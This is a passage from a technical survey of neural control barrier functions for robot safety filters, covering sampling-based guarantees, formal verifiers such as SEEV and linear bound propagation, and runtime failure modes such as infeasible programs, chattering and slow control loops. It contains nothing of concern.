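samples, where δ is the chance that the guarantee is wrong and D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of barriers is. For ε = δ = 0.001 and a modest D of 100, this gives 5.3 million samples. A fresh test of one fixed barrier needs about 6,900.

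Split conformal prediction is the version that tolerates outliers. It sorts the N scores from highest to lowest and takes the l-th one, called q̂, so that l − 1 samples may exceed it. With confidence 1 − β, at least a share 1 − ε of all states have a score of q̂ or less, provided that

I_{1−ε}(N − l + 1, l) ≤ β

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function. For l = 1 the condition becomes (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, the same as before. With 10,000 samples and β = 0.001, ignoring the nine worst (l = 10) raises ε from 0.07% to 0.23%. *Verification of neural reachable tubes via scenario optimization and conformal prediction* describes this exchange as one between resilience to outlier errors, which it considers inevitable in a learned value function, and the strength of the guarantee. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) similarly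 uses a scenario bound that permits a set number of sampled constraints to fail.

### CP-NCBF: one margin for all conditions

Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CP-NCBF*, build conformal prediction into the training of a neural CBF. The score of a state is the largest of three numbers:

1. −h(x) if the state belongs to the set labelled safe, otherwise zero.
2. h(x) plus a small constant if the state belongs to the unsafe set, otherwise zero.
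3. −ḣ − α(h), the amount by which the barrier condition fails under the filter's action.

A state that meets all the conditions scores zero. Training starts with the ordinary hinge loss and no margin. The algorithm then calibrates by drawing N random states and computing q̂. If q̂ is zero, training is finished. Otherwise, the algorithm sets the margin in the loss to q̂, retrains the network and calibrates again.

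The theorem guarantees, with high confidence, that the three conditions hold at a chosen share of the state space. It does not cover trajectories. The stated confidence applies to a single calibration. If a designer allows ten rounds and stops at the first pass, each round adds a chance of a false pass, so with β = 0.001 the overall chance can be as high as 1%.

The single score also doesn't show how much of the error lies in the unsafe set. In the paper's first test, a ground vehicle with three state variables has to avoid a square obstacle in a square arena, and the unsafe set is exactly 1% of the state space. The target was a 99.9% guarantee. The theorem allows all of the remaining 0.1% to lie in the unsafe set, so 10% of that set could be classified as safe.

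In the plots, the safe region of an ordinary neural CBF overlapped the obstacle, while the regions of CP-NCBF and of the 2024 method with enforced Lipschitz limits did not. CP-NCBF's region was visibly larger than the Lipschitz method's. The other two tests used an aerial vehicle with six state variables and a four-legged robot with eight. The Lipschitz method could not run on either, because its grid of samples is practical only up to five dimensions. For the aerial vehicle, raising the guarantee from 99.5% to 99.9% made the safe region smaller.

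Tayal, Singh and colleagues also report that the safety rates they measured over five random seeds agreed closely with the theoretical guarantees. This agreement is encouraging, but it does not follow from the theorem. The guarantee is about the share of states that meet the conditions, while the experiment measured how often the system stayed safe. For the reasons given above, the two numbers can differ widely in either direction.

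### CPED-NCBF: a margin for each condition

*CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) applies the same idea to barriers learned from demonstrations, using the data layout of Robey and colleagues. It calibrates separate margins for the safe samples, the unsafe layer and the barrier condition, each on held-out samples from its own set. The guarantee therefore limits the share of violations within each set, including a small unsafe set that would count for little in an average over all samples.

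They state the theorem with confidence 1 − β for all three sets together, but each of the three calibrations can fail with probability β, which guarantees a joint confidence of only 1 − 3β. The difference is small when β is small. A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes independent samples, but neighbouring states on one demonstration are very similar. Splitting them at random into training and test data therefore makes the test too easy.

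The experiments compare against a barrier trained with fixed margins. On Robey's planar system, the filtered system was given larger and larger circles to follow, most of which ran outside the permitted area.

| Training samples | Fixed margins | Calibrated margins |
|---|---|---|
| 390 | unsafe at every radius | safe up to 1.1 |
| 650 | safe up to 0.7 | safe up to 2.5 |
| 910 | safe up to 1.1 | safe up to 2.7 |
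| 1,430 | safe up to 1.1 | safe up to 2.7 |

For a wheeled robot that had to drive around an obstacle, they simulated 100 trajectories and measured the safety rate.

| Margins | 1,000 training samples | 5,000 training samples | 10,000 training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Calibrated | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

Calibration helps most when data are scarce. The network then makes larger errors on the held-out samples, which widens the margins and makes the barrier very cautious. With 10,000 samples the two methods tie, since they differ by 0.3 points, less than one trajectory in a hundred. These tests support calibrated margins as a training technique but do not test the theorem, which would require counting violations in a large fresh sample of states.

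MS and colleagues sampled densely near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, which is sensible because a filter spends much of its time there. This sampling changes what the percentage in a guarantee means, so a guarantee of 99% under such a distribution can be more informative than one of 99.9% under a uniform distribution.

### How to read a claim of "verified on samples"

The following steps take a reader from such a claim to what it establishes.

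1. Look for a Lipschitz constant or another bound on what happens between samples. If there is none, the claim is about a share of states, however many samples the authors used.
2. If there is one, multiply it by the spacing and compare the product with the margin at the samples. Then find out where the constant came from. A computed upper bound supports a claim about every state. The steepest slope among sampled pairs does not.
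3. See which conditions the test covered. Correct signs on safe and unsafe samples show only that h classifies states well. The barrier condition needs its own test, with an action that respects the limits of the actuators.
4. Identify the distribution behind the percentage, and convert the violating share into a share of the smallest set that matters, such as the unsafe set or a band along the edge of the region.
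5. Check that the test samples are independent of each other and of the training data, and count how many candidates failed before one passed.
6. If a paper reports no violations but gives no bound, divide 7 by the number of samples for 99.9% confidence, or 3 for 95%. Multiply the result by the number of steps in a run. If the product is close to 1 or above it, the test says almost nothing about whole runs, even under the favourable assumption that the system visits states as the test sampled them.
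7. If the evidence consists of simulated runs, apply the same division to the number of runs, and note the nominal policy. A more aggressive policy needs a new test.

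## Proving the barrier conditions over whole regions of states

The ε-net argument can prove the barrier conditions at every state, but it needs very dense samples. A formal verifier instead divides the state space into pieces and computes bounds on the network that hold throughout each piece.

Let X be the bounded part of the state space under study. The verifier has to prove two statements for every x in X:

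1. If x is in the failure set, then h(x) < 0.
2. If h(x) ≥ 0, then L_f h(x) + max over allowed u of L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Most tools search for a counterexample, a state where one of the barrier conditions fails. If no counterexample exists, the barrier is valid. A verifier is sound if every barrier it accepts is valid, and complete if it also determines whether each barrier is valid. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes fail to accept a valid barrier.

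By Nagumo's theorem, checking the states on the region's boundary, where h(x) = 0, is enough to prove that the system can stay inside the region. Verifiers for ReLU networks use this shortcut, but they must handle points where the network is not differentiable separately.

### A barrier that fails at a corner

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example with two state variables and one action, which has no limits:

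ẋ₁ = x₁ + u

ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂

The state must stay within distance 3 of the origin. The candidate is h(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which a ReLU network with four units can represent exactly. The region where h ≥ 0 is a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin, well inside the permitted disc. Away from the axes, the gradient of h exists and both of its entries are 1 or −1, so the action affects ḣ and a large enough action satisfies the barrier condition. Random samples would show no violation, because they almost never land on an axis.

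The system still leaves the diamond. At the top corner, (0, 1), ẋ₂ is 5 regardless of the action. Keeping h from falling requires an action of about −5 or less just to the right of the corner and about +5 or more just to the left, so no single action works on both sides. From any state in the diamond with x₂ above 0.2, x₂ keeps rising until the system is outside.

To handle kinks, Zhang and colleagues derive an exact condition from a generalised form of Nagumo's theorem. Where several linear pieces of the network meet at a boundary state, at least one piece must have an allowed action that steers the state into it (or along its edge) without lowering h there. At the top of the diamond, moving into the right-hand piece requires u ≥ 0, but keeping h from falling there requires u ≤ −5. The left-hand piece has the mirror-image conflict, so the candidate correctly fails the condition. A filter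 that uses a ReLU barrier must satisfy the same condition, so at a kink it solves one quadratic program per piece and takes the solution closest to the nominal action.

### Checking a ReLU network piece by piece

Within one activation region, h is linear and its gradient is constant. This turns the check of infinitely many boundary states into a finite number of smaller problems. The 2023 method has three steps:

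1. Lay a coarse grid of boxes over the state space, compute upper and lower bounds on h in each box, and keep the boxes where h could be zero.
2. In each remaining box, find the units that could switch on or off and list the possible combinations. Use linear programs to keep the activation regions that contain a state with h = 0, and list the groups of regions that meet at such a state.
3. In each region, search for a boundary state that lies in the failure set or from which no allowed action keeps ḣ ≥ 0. Then check each group of regions against the condition for kinks.

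A solver can search for a state where every action fails without checking each action. At a fixed state, the requirements on the action u are linear inequalities. By Farkas' lemma, they have no solution exactly when some non-negative combination of them is a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. The solver can therefore search for a state together with the weights of such a combination. This is a nonlinear program in general, but for a single region it becomes a linear program if f is linear, g is constant and the actions have no limits.

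These were the run times for the largest network in three groups of tests in 2023:

| System | Hidden layers | Regions on the boundary | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state polynomial benchmark | 2 layers of 512 | 1,150 | 620 s |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree trunk, three states | 2 layers of 64 | 6,545 | 11,749 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous, six states | 3 layers of 32 | 207,405 | 13,906 s |

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with dReal and Z3, two general solvers for logical formulas over the real numbers. dReal finished three of the 24 networks and Z3 finished one within time limits of three or six hours. dReal was slightly faster than their method on one two-state network with a single layer of 20 units.

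With three state variables, finding the regions took all but 18 of the 11,749 seconds. The number of state variables had the largest effect on computation time, because adding variables multiplies the number of both boxes and regions.

The method also avoids false alarms caused by the choice of controller. Earlier verifiers fixed one controller and checked ḣ under its actions. With the nominal policy fixed, dReal rejected a barrier for the aircraft because ḣ was −1.30 at a state just inside the boundary. The drift alone raised h at that state, so the aircraft could have stayed safe without steering, and the violation came from the nominal policy rather than the barrier.

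The last step can fail, though, because solvers for nonlinear programs often return a local optimum, as Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*. Such a solver can stop at a state that satisfies the conditions and miss a counterexample elsewhere in the same region. The conditions are exact, but the result is reliable only if the solver finds the true optimum every time.

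### Fewer regions and cheaper checks

Verification takes more computation when there are more regions on the boundary, so a designer can train the network to have fewer. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the training loss for this purpose. The term groups samples where h is close to zero into clusters and penalises samples in the same cluster for having different units on. Whether a unit is on is not a differentiable function of its input, so the term replaces it with a steep sigmoid of that input.

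For the six-state spacecraft and a network with four layers of eight units, the strongest setting of the extra term cut the number of regions from 6,371 to 627, and the barrier covered as much of the safe set as before. With two layers of 16 units, verification timed out without the term, while the strongest setting left 13,930 regions. In one three-state test, however, the term reduced the covered share of the safe set by about 6%.

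SEEV also finds the regions differently, by searching along the boundary so that it never has to cover the rest of the state space. A line from a safe state to an unsafe one must cross the boundary, so SEEV draws such a line and locates a first region where it crosses. It then flips one unit at a time and uses linear programs to test whether the neighbouring region also touches the boundary. The search follows one connected piece of the boundary, so a designer has to repeat it for any others.

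The checks that need the least computation run first. For example, if the drift raises h in every region adjoining a kink, u = 0 satisfies the condition there and the exact test is unnecessary. For the remaining problems, the guarantee relies on the solver dReal, which avoids the risk of stopping at a local optimum.

| System | Hidden layers | 2023 method | SEEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 2 layers of 512 | 631 s | 3.3 s |
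| Three states | 1 layer of 128 | 207 s | 20.6 s |
| Six states (spacecraft) | 4 layers of 8 | 299 s | 60 s |
| Eight states | 4 layers of 16 | over 3 hours | 22.4 s |

The eight-state benchmark took less time to verify than the six-state spacecraft, even though its network was larger, so the number of state variables is only a rough guide to verification time. The spacecraft was also the only system in the table for which verification spent time checking the kinks, about 14 of its 60 seconds.

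### Proving that a barrier is invalid

A designer whose barrier fails a sound but incomplete check doesn't know whether to retrain the network or use a better verifier. Ren and colleagues give a test for ReLU networks that can show whether the barrier is valid. It covers systems ẋ = f(x), in which the controller is already fixed. The region is invariant exactly when the slope of h along the motion is non-negative at every boundary state, in every linear piece that the boundary crosses or follows along a face.

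This test checks each piece separately. If ten pieces meet at a point, it considers at most ten pieces, while the 2023 method may have to consider 1,023 combinations. Separate checks are enough when the controller is fixed, because the system then moves in only one direction from that point, and that direction has to pass the test for every piece that meets there. They are not enough when the action has yet to be chosen. In the diamond, each piece has an action that satisfies its condition, but no single action satisfies the conditions of all the pieces.

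One can still use the test on a control barrier function by first choosing a continuous controller. If the test succeeds, that controller keeps the system inside the region, so the region is control-invariant. If the test fails, the system leaves the region under that controller, but another controller might keep it inside.

The procedure first uses ordinary optimisation to look for a boundary state where h falls. Any such state disproves the barrier, even if it is not the worst one. If the optimiser finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists. For nonlinear systems dReal works with a small tolerance, so it returns either a proof or an inconclusive result, which is a state that violates the condition to within that tolerance.

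Ren and colleagues tried the test on 24 trained barriers for systems with two to six state variables. It proved 17 valid and 7 invalid. The 2023 method verified five of them, all for the two-state system, and otherwise gave no answer or ran out of memory. Seven failures in 24 are a good reason not to assume that a trained network is valid. Computing time remains a problem, though. The new test took 31,113 seconds, or more than eight and a half hours, for a six-state system and a network with just two layers of 12 units.

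### Linear bounds for smooth networks

Over a small enough piece of the state space, a tanh network lies between two linear functions, although it is not exactly linear on any region. Linear bound propagation finds these functions by placing one straight line above each unit's curve and one below it, then combining these bounds layer by layer. It also works for sigmoid and ReLU units.

The barrier condition also needs bounds on the gradient of h. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer, and the entries of these matrices vary with the state. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* handles the products with the McCormick relaxation. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

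pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀

The right side is linear in p and q. The method applies this bound from the last layer back to the first, then once more to the product of the gradient and the dynamics. For f and g, it uses a first-order Taylor expansion with a guaranteed bound on the error. This gives a linear lower bound on the left side of the barrier condition. A linear function reaches its minimum over a triangle at one of the corners, so the final check takes only a few evaluations.

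The car example shows why linear bounds are better than plain intervals. With the cautious barrier h = d − v²/8, full braking gives ḣ = −v + 5v/4 = v/4, which is at least 2 at speeds between 8 and 12 m/s. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets minimums of −12 and 10, so its lower bound on ḣ is −2 and the check is inconclusive. Splitting the range at 10 m/s gives lower bounds of 0 and 0.5, so both halves pass. Linear bounds account for both terms depending on the same speed, so they prove the whole range in one step.

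The exact barrier, h = d − v²/10, satisfies its condition with no margin at the edge of the region, so using separate intervals gives a negative lower bound there, no matter how finely the range is split.

The verifier covers the state space with simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). For each simplex, it checks whether the lower bound proves the conditions or the upper bound proves a violation. If neither does, it splits the simplex along its longest edge and checks the pieces. The small simplices are therefore concentrated where h or the barrier condition is close to zero. A graphics card can process many simplices at once.

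The paper reports six benchmarks with tanh networks, and the method proved all six barriers valid. The comparison uses dReal on the same networks.

| Hidden layers | Pieces examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no result |
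| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no result |

Networks with two layers of 64 units took from under two seconds to 36 minutes to verify. Network size matters less here than the system and the barrier's margin. All the tests ran on an old graphics card with 6 GB of memory. Current hardware would be considerably faster, but the number of pieces would still grow the same way with the number of state variables.

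### Training in a loop with the verifier

When a verifier finds a violation, the designer can use it as training data. This is counterexample-guided training, and it repeats three steps:

1. Train the network on the current data.
2. Run the verifier. If it proves the conditions, stop.
3. Otherwise add the violating states, often with some points around them, and return to the first step.

If the loop stops at step 2 with a sound verifier, the barrier is valid regardless of how the network was trained. But the loop may never stop. The network may be too small to represent a valid barrier. As in adversarial training, correcting one state can break the condition at another. A verifier with loose bounds can also keep rejecting a valid barrier. In practice, designers set a maximum number of rounds or stop the loop by hand.

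Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, run such a loop with a verifier that bounds the value, the gradient and the motion separately, as in the interval example for the car. It splits boxes where it cannot prove the conditions until they reach a minimum size, then adds the centres of the unresolved boxes to the training data. Some of these centres may not be violations. A second network learns the discounted safety value and picks the action for the barrier condition, to keep training from getting stuck early.

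One test of the loop used an inverted pendulum and a tanh network of 36 units. After 200 passes through a fixed dataset, the barrier still violated its condition in some areas. Training then continued with counterexamples added after every 20 passes, and the verifier accepted the network after 240 passes in total. The whole run took 1,214 seconds. A loop with a general logic solver reached its limit of 100 rounds after 5,312 seconds, with violations at 0.77% of test points. It took longer partly because the logic solver needed 1.34 seconds per counterexample, compared with 0.004 seconds for the box method.

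An ordinary neural CBF without verification took only 585 seconds and violated the condition at 0.0013% of the test points, or about 13 in a million. A test with 10,000 random samples would probably miss such violations. The unverified CBF's safe region was also visibly smaller, because its training started from a hand-chosen safe set. Wang and colleagues note that the time and memory their verifier needs grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

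### Putting the proof inside the loss

The set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues needs no separate verifier, because a loss of zero proves that the barrier conditions hold. It represents sets of states as zonotopes, which are projections of higher-dimensional cubes and are easy to pass through linear layers. To cover the boundary h = 0, whose shape changes at every training step, the algorithm repeatedly splits the state space and discards the parts where h cannot be zero.

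Set-based training produced a proof in every run on 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, each run ten times from different random starting weights. The average time per benchmark ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that uses counterexample-guided training, succeeded in 80% of runs on an eight-state benchmark and took 48 seconds on average, compared with one second for set-based training. On a two-state system with exponential terms, FOSSIL was faster, taking 0.1 seconds compared with 19 for set-based training.

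The perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable network for each benchmark. For a four-state linear system, a single linear layer worked every time, whereas a network with three linear layers succeeded in 30 to 50% of runs. For the system with exponential terms, the single layer never succeeded within 10,000 passes. A single linear layer can only represent a flat boundary, so its success on the four-state system shows that the separation problem was easy. That success is weak evidence that the method would work on harder systems of the same size. Like the counterexample loop, training may also never end, because the algorithm runs until the loss reaches zero.

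The method has no control input, so the designer of a safety filter would have to choose a fixed controller first, as with the test by Ren and colleagues.

### Certificates when the coefficients are unknown

All the verifiers so far need a formula for the dynamics. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* relaxes this requirement for discrete-time systems, again without a control input. The designer must list the terms that might appear in the equations, such as x₁, x₂ and sin²(x₁), so only the coefficients are unknown. If the measurements are noise-free and the data are varied enough, the coefficients can be computed from a single trajectory by linear algebra. The paper's main example has six possible terms and required a trajectory of only seven states.

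The verifier can then treat the recovered equations like equations written by hand. The guarantee therefore depends on the list containing every true term and on the data being free of noise. If a real robot has friction that is missing from the list, the proof does not apply to that robot.

The method also relaxes the barrier condition. An ordinary barrier certificate of this kind doesn't let h fall at any step. A k-inductive one permits temporary dips, under four conditions (with positive meaning safe):

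1. h is at least zero at every starting state.
2. h is below −(k − 1)ε at every unsafe state.
3. In one step, h falls by at most ε.
4. After k steps, h is at least as high as it was before them.

If h starts at or above 0, it can fall by at most ε in each of the next k − 1 steps before the fourth condition brings it back up. So h never drops below −(k − 1)ε, and the system never reaches an unsafe state. The third condition has to hold only where h ≥ −(k − 1)ε, and the fourth only where h ≥ 0.

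In the main example, k was 2, ε was 0.1 and the network had four hidden units. The first candidate failed, but dReal accepted the second, which was retrained with 20 points near the counterexample. The second candidate fails the ordinary conditions, so it passed only because the relaxed conditions permit a dip. In another example, with k = 3 and two hidden units, the loop needed seven rounds. These problems are very small, and according to the paper, the approach keeps the scaling limits of logic solvers.

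### Carrying a proof from one obstacle to every map

A verified barrier normally applies to one arrangement of obstacles. If someone moves an obstacle, the designer has to verify the barrier again and perhaps retrain it. Bhave and Khound ask when a barrier that describes the machine relative to a single obstacle can be verified once and reused for every obstacle.

The main condition is closure, which means that the rate of change of the relative coordinates depends only on those coordinates and the action. If closure holds and the barrier conditions hold over a whole set of relative positions, then the barrier conditions provably hold for every obstacle at those relative positions, wherever the obstacle is.

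A barrier condition can fail when the coordinates leave out information that affects braking, such as the direction from a planar aircraft to an obstacle. If the obstacle is above, the aircraft can slow its climb only by cutting thrust, so its deceleration is at most that of gravity. If the obstacle is below, it can brake with its full thrust minus gravity. Without the direction, both situations can have the same coordinates. In simulations of 65 fast approaches from below where braking could have prevented a collision, the aircraft collided 16 times when the barrier left out the direction and 5 times when it was included. A designer can still leave out the direction by checking the condition for the worst possible one, but must then assume the weaker braking everywhere.

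Counting independent variables before training can show whether a barrier's inputs omit information. A quadrotor has 12 state variables, and a spherical obstacle adds four for its centre and radius. Moving the quadrotor and obstacle together through space, or rotating them together about the vertical axis, doesn't affect safety, so four of the 16 variables are redundant and 12 remain. The quadrotor barrier that did badly near hover used coordinates that captured only nine independent numbers. The better one used coordinates that captured all 12, and the rates of change of those coordinates depend only on the coordinates themselves and the control inputs.

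The transfer theorem is proved, but it assumes that the conditions hold over the whole set, which the experiments do not fully establish. For a double integrator and the planar aircraft, Bhave and Khound drew small boxes at random and applied linear bound propagation to each. This method proved the barrier condition in 99.6% of the double integrator's boxes and 97.2% of the aircraft's. Each proof covers its entire box, but the boxes cover a tiny part of the space. Covering the double integrator's space with a uniform grid would take more than a hundred trillion boxes of the same size. The condition itself failed at about 0.04% of sampled points, so no verifier could have certified that checked set in full. For the quadrotor, Bhave and Khound checked only individual states.

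The evidence that carries over to a new map is therefore a measured success rate rather than a proof of safety. Even a complete check would guarantee safety only while a single action can satisfy the conditions for all nearby obstacles at once and the machine stays within the checked range of relative states.

None of the 576 simulated quadrotor runs that started from rest ended in a collision. The controller in those runs also simulated each action one step ahead and could fall back on emergency braking. Without these safeguards, which the theorem does not cover, 5 of the 576 runs ended in a collision.

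### Choosing a verifier

The choice depends first on whether the dynamics are known and whether the action is still open, then on the activation function.

| Situation | Method to try first | Largest case reported |
|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics, open action, ReLU | SEEV | six-state spacecraft, 4 layers of 8, 60 s |
| Known dynamics, open action, tanh or sigmoid | Linear bound propagation | 2 layers of 64, three million pieces, 36 minutes |
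| Known dynamics, fixed controller, ReLU | Ren and colleagues | six states, 2 layers of 12, over 8 hours |
| Known dynamics, fixed controller, no network yet | Set-based training | nine states, about 1 s |
| Unknown coefficients, known terms, no control input | k-inductive certificates | two states, 4 hidden units |

With two or three state variables, most of these methods are practical, so the designer can choose the network that gives the best filter. This is usually a smooth network, because the CBF-QP uses the network's gradient. With about four or more variables, it helps to plan for verification before training by choosing a small network, a margin in the barrier condition, and as few state variables as the task allows. For a ReLU network, it also helps to add the loss term that reduces the number of regions.

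If a verifier finishes without a result, the most useful next step is to check where the unresolved regions lie. If it keeps splitting regions along the boundary without resolving them, this suggests that the barrier has too little margin and needs retraining. Confirmed counterexamples should be added to the training data. If the problem appears only under one fixed controller, a verifier that checks whether any allowed action works may accept the same barrier.

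When the dynamics come from a neural network, linear bound propagation can bound that network too. The proof then applies only to the learned model, and differences between the model and the real system need separate treatment. None of these methods has yet proved the barrier conditions over the whole region for a controlled system with a dozen or more state variables, such as the 12-state quadrotor or the 16-state F-16.

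## Running the filter and recognising its failures

Even a proved barrier keeps a machine safe only if the filter has the true state, uses the right model and acts without delay. These assumptions hold only approximately on a real machine, and many trained barriers have no proof. The designer therefore needs to know what each kind of failure looks like in operation.

### One control cycle

A running filter repeats five steps:

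1. Estimate the state x from the sensors and note the time of the measurement.
2. Compute f and g from the model, and h, L_f h and L_g h from the network.
3. Check whether any allowed action meets the barrier condition. With actuator limits of ±ū_j, the largest available ḣ is L_f h + Σ_j |(L_g h)_j| ū_j, as in the training loss.
4. If such an action exists, solve the CBF-QP for the one closest to the nominal action. Otherwise, use a fallback action.
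5. Send the action to the actuators, which hold it until the next cycle.

A small processor can run the filter quickly. *Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation* (Kamaldar, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a trained barrier into code for a microcontroller. The code computes each value in the network together with its rate of change in a chosen direction. One pass in the direction f gives h and L_f h, and one pass for each actuator gives L_g h. With networks of up to 4,417 parameters, the longest measured filter step took 0.52 ms, or 13% of the cycle at 250 Hz. Backpropagation was faster in the main tests, but its memory use grows with the number of layers. Approximating the derivatives by finite differences gave errors about a thousand times larger.

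The tests also showed a weakness of ReLU networks, whose derivatives jump at kinks. At one of 10,000 states, the computed derivatives were off by about 3% although h was almost exact, probably because rounding put the state on the wrong side of a kink. Kamaldar tested the filter's control of a machine only in simulation and did not verify the barriers.

### A LiDAR filter in flight

In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024), Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues ran a neural CBF on a 2.6 kg quadrotor without a map. The network receives 32 distances from a horizontal LiDAR scan, and the quadrotor's position and velocity relative to where it took the scan. The filter limits the horizontal acceleration to 2 m/s².

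In unknown surroundings, nobody can predict how the scan will change as the robot moves, so the filter can't compute the full rate of change of h. Harms and colleagues therefore treat each scan as a separate, fixed barrier. The filter adopts a new scan only if the robot is inside that scan's safe region. Otherwise, it keeps the old scan and tracks the robot's movement by integrating its velocity. This switching keeps the robot safe if the barrier for every scan is valid. However, the barrier condition failed on 1.1% of held-out samples under the controller trained alongside h.

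The filter ran 20 times per second, and the network took 4.4 ms of each cycle. In a corridor, the nominal policy constantly accelerated forwards, and the filter steered the robot past the obstacles and stopped it in front of the last one. In a forest, a human operator tried to fly the robot into trees, and the filter kept it from hitting them. These flights show that the method can work on hardware, but the paper gives no failure rate for them.

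### No action meets the barrier condition

When the solver finds no solution to the CBF-QP, the check in step 3 helps find the cause. If h is negative, the machine is already outside the region. If h is non-negative but no action passes the check, the barrier is invalid at that state. If every barrier passes on its own but the CBF-QP still has no solution, the constraints conflict.

Kamaldar's barrier for an inverted pendulum had no feasible action at 1,797 of the 25,036 grid points that counted as safe, or about 7%. When no action is feasible, the compiled filter uses the allowed action that raises h fastest or, if none raises it, the one that lowers it least. For the car 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s, this is full braking. The car still crashes, but at 3.2 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

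Many filters use a slack variable s instead, which lets the program violate the barrier condition at a cost:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² + w·s subject to L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −α(h) − s and s ≥ 0

Harms and colleagues use this form with a large weight w. The program always has a solution, so the solver no longer reports an error when the barrier is invalid, and h can fall below zero without warning.

If w is too small, the filter violates the condition even when it could satisfy it. At 12 m and 10 m/s, with a coasting driver, the car needs to brake at 4 m/s². With w = 3, the program returns only 3 m/s², because braking harder would add more to the objective than it would remove from the penalty. The filter applies the full 4 m/s² only if w is at least 4, or at least 9 if the driver is at full throttle. Penalising s² instead always leaves a small violation in such cases. The designer should therefore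 test the weight with the most extreme nominal action, log s, and count every value above the solver's tolerance as a violation.

### The action has no effect on h

A filter can pass an extreme action right at the edge of the region if L_g h is zero there. For the car, L_g h = v/5, which is zero at a standstill. If the car is parked 3 cm from the wall, ḣ is zero whatever the driver does, so the filter passes full throttle (5 m/s²). After 0.1 s, the car is moving at 0.5 m/s and is 0.5 cm from the wall, but it needs 2.5 cm to stop.

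Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, cite a proof that every smooth barrier with a closed and bounded region has states where L_g h is zero. They call a filter inactive when every allowed action meets the barrier condition. With the limits from step 3, this happens when

L_f h + α(h) ≥ Σ_j |(L_g h)_j| ū_j

It is normal for the filter to be inactive deep inside the region. Inactivity is dangerous where h is so small that applying the worst action for one cycle could make it negative, so the designer should search for states where the filter is inactive and h is this small.

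Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*, simulated a filter with an elliptical safe region. The system left the region even though the filter ran a thousand times per second. They propose three remedies:

- Add a term to the CBF-QP that pulls the action towards a known safe controller, more strongly as L_g h approaches zero.
- Shift or rotate the region so that L_g h vanishes only where the nominal policy is safe, then check the barrier again.
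- Replace the barrier with several linear ones for which L_g h is never close to zero. This works only for convex regions.

The 2024 paper on inactive filters extends the multiple-barrier approach and reports tests on a real quadrotor. With a single barrier, the command chattered and the quadrotor left the safe set, whereas it stayed inside with several.

L_g h can also vanish where the drift violates the barrier condition, and then no action can satisfy the condition. This is why Kamaldar's pendulum had no feasible action at some states where it swung quickly through the upright position.

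### Chattering near the edge

Chattering means that the command jumps back and forth between cycles. It can happen even if the barrier and the model are exact. Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the driver holds full throttle, and the filter with α(h) = h runs every 0.1 s. For the first 2.4 s, the filter brakes. The car is then moving at 0.15 m/s, 20 cm from the wall. The next nine commands, in m/s² of braking, are

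−1.6, 2.3, −5, 4.2, 2.2, −5, 4.7, 0.3, −5

where negative numbers mean throttle. After the last command, the car is 2 mm from the wall at 0.5 m/s and can no longer avoid touching it. At low speed, L_g h is so small that a slight change in speed changes the required braking a great deal, and the actuators hold each command for too long.

You can find the cause of chattering by plotting the states where the command jumps and repeating the run with a shorter cycle. If the jumps occur where L_g h is small and get smaller as the cycle shortens, the cause is the same as in this example. If they stay at the same states, a kink in the network is more likely, and a smooth network should help.

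A 5 cm buffer is enough for this car, because one cycle of full throttle from a standstill lowers h by that much. The filter can use h − 0.05 in place of h and brake fully whenever no action meets the stricter condition. The fallback has to specify braking because, if L_g h is exactly zero, every action raises h equally fast, and Kamaldar's rule would give the one closest to the nominal action, which is full throttle.

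### Slow control loops

The barrier condition limits how fast h falls at the moment of measurement, but the actuators hold the action for the whole cycle. At 12 m and 10 m/s, the filter requires braking of 4 m/s². If the car holds this for 0.1 s, it reaches 11.02 m and 9.6 m/s, so

h = 11.02 − 9.6²/10 = 1.804

The continuous-time condition guarantees that h is at least 2e^(−0.1) = 1.810. By the end of the cycle, h is falling at 1.92 per second, while the condition allows only 1.80. The 6 mm shortfall is harmless because the next cycle starts from the lower value and requires harder braking. But if the car held the same command for 1.4 s, h would reach zero.

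With α(h) = γh and a control cycle of length T, h can fall by a fraction of roughly γT in one cycle, so γT should be well below 1. A larger γ lets the system approach the boundary of the safe set faster, but it requires a shorter cycle.

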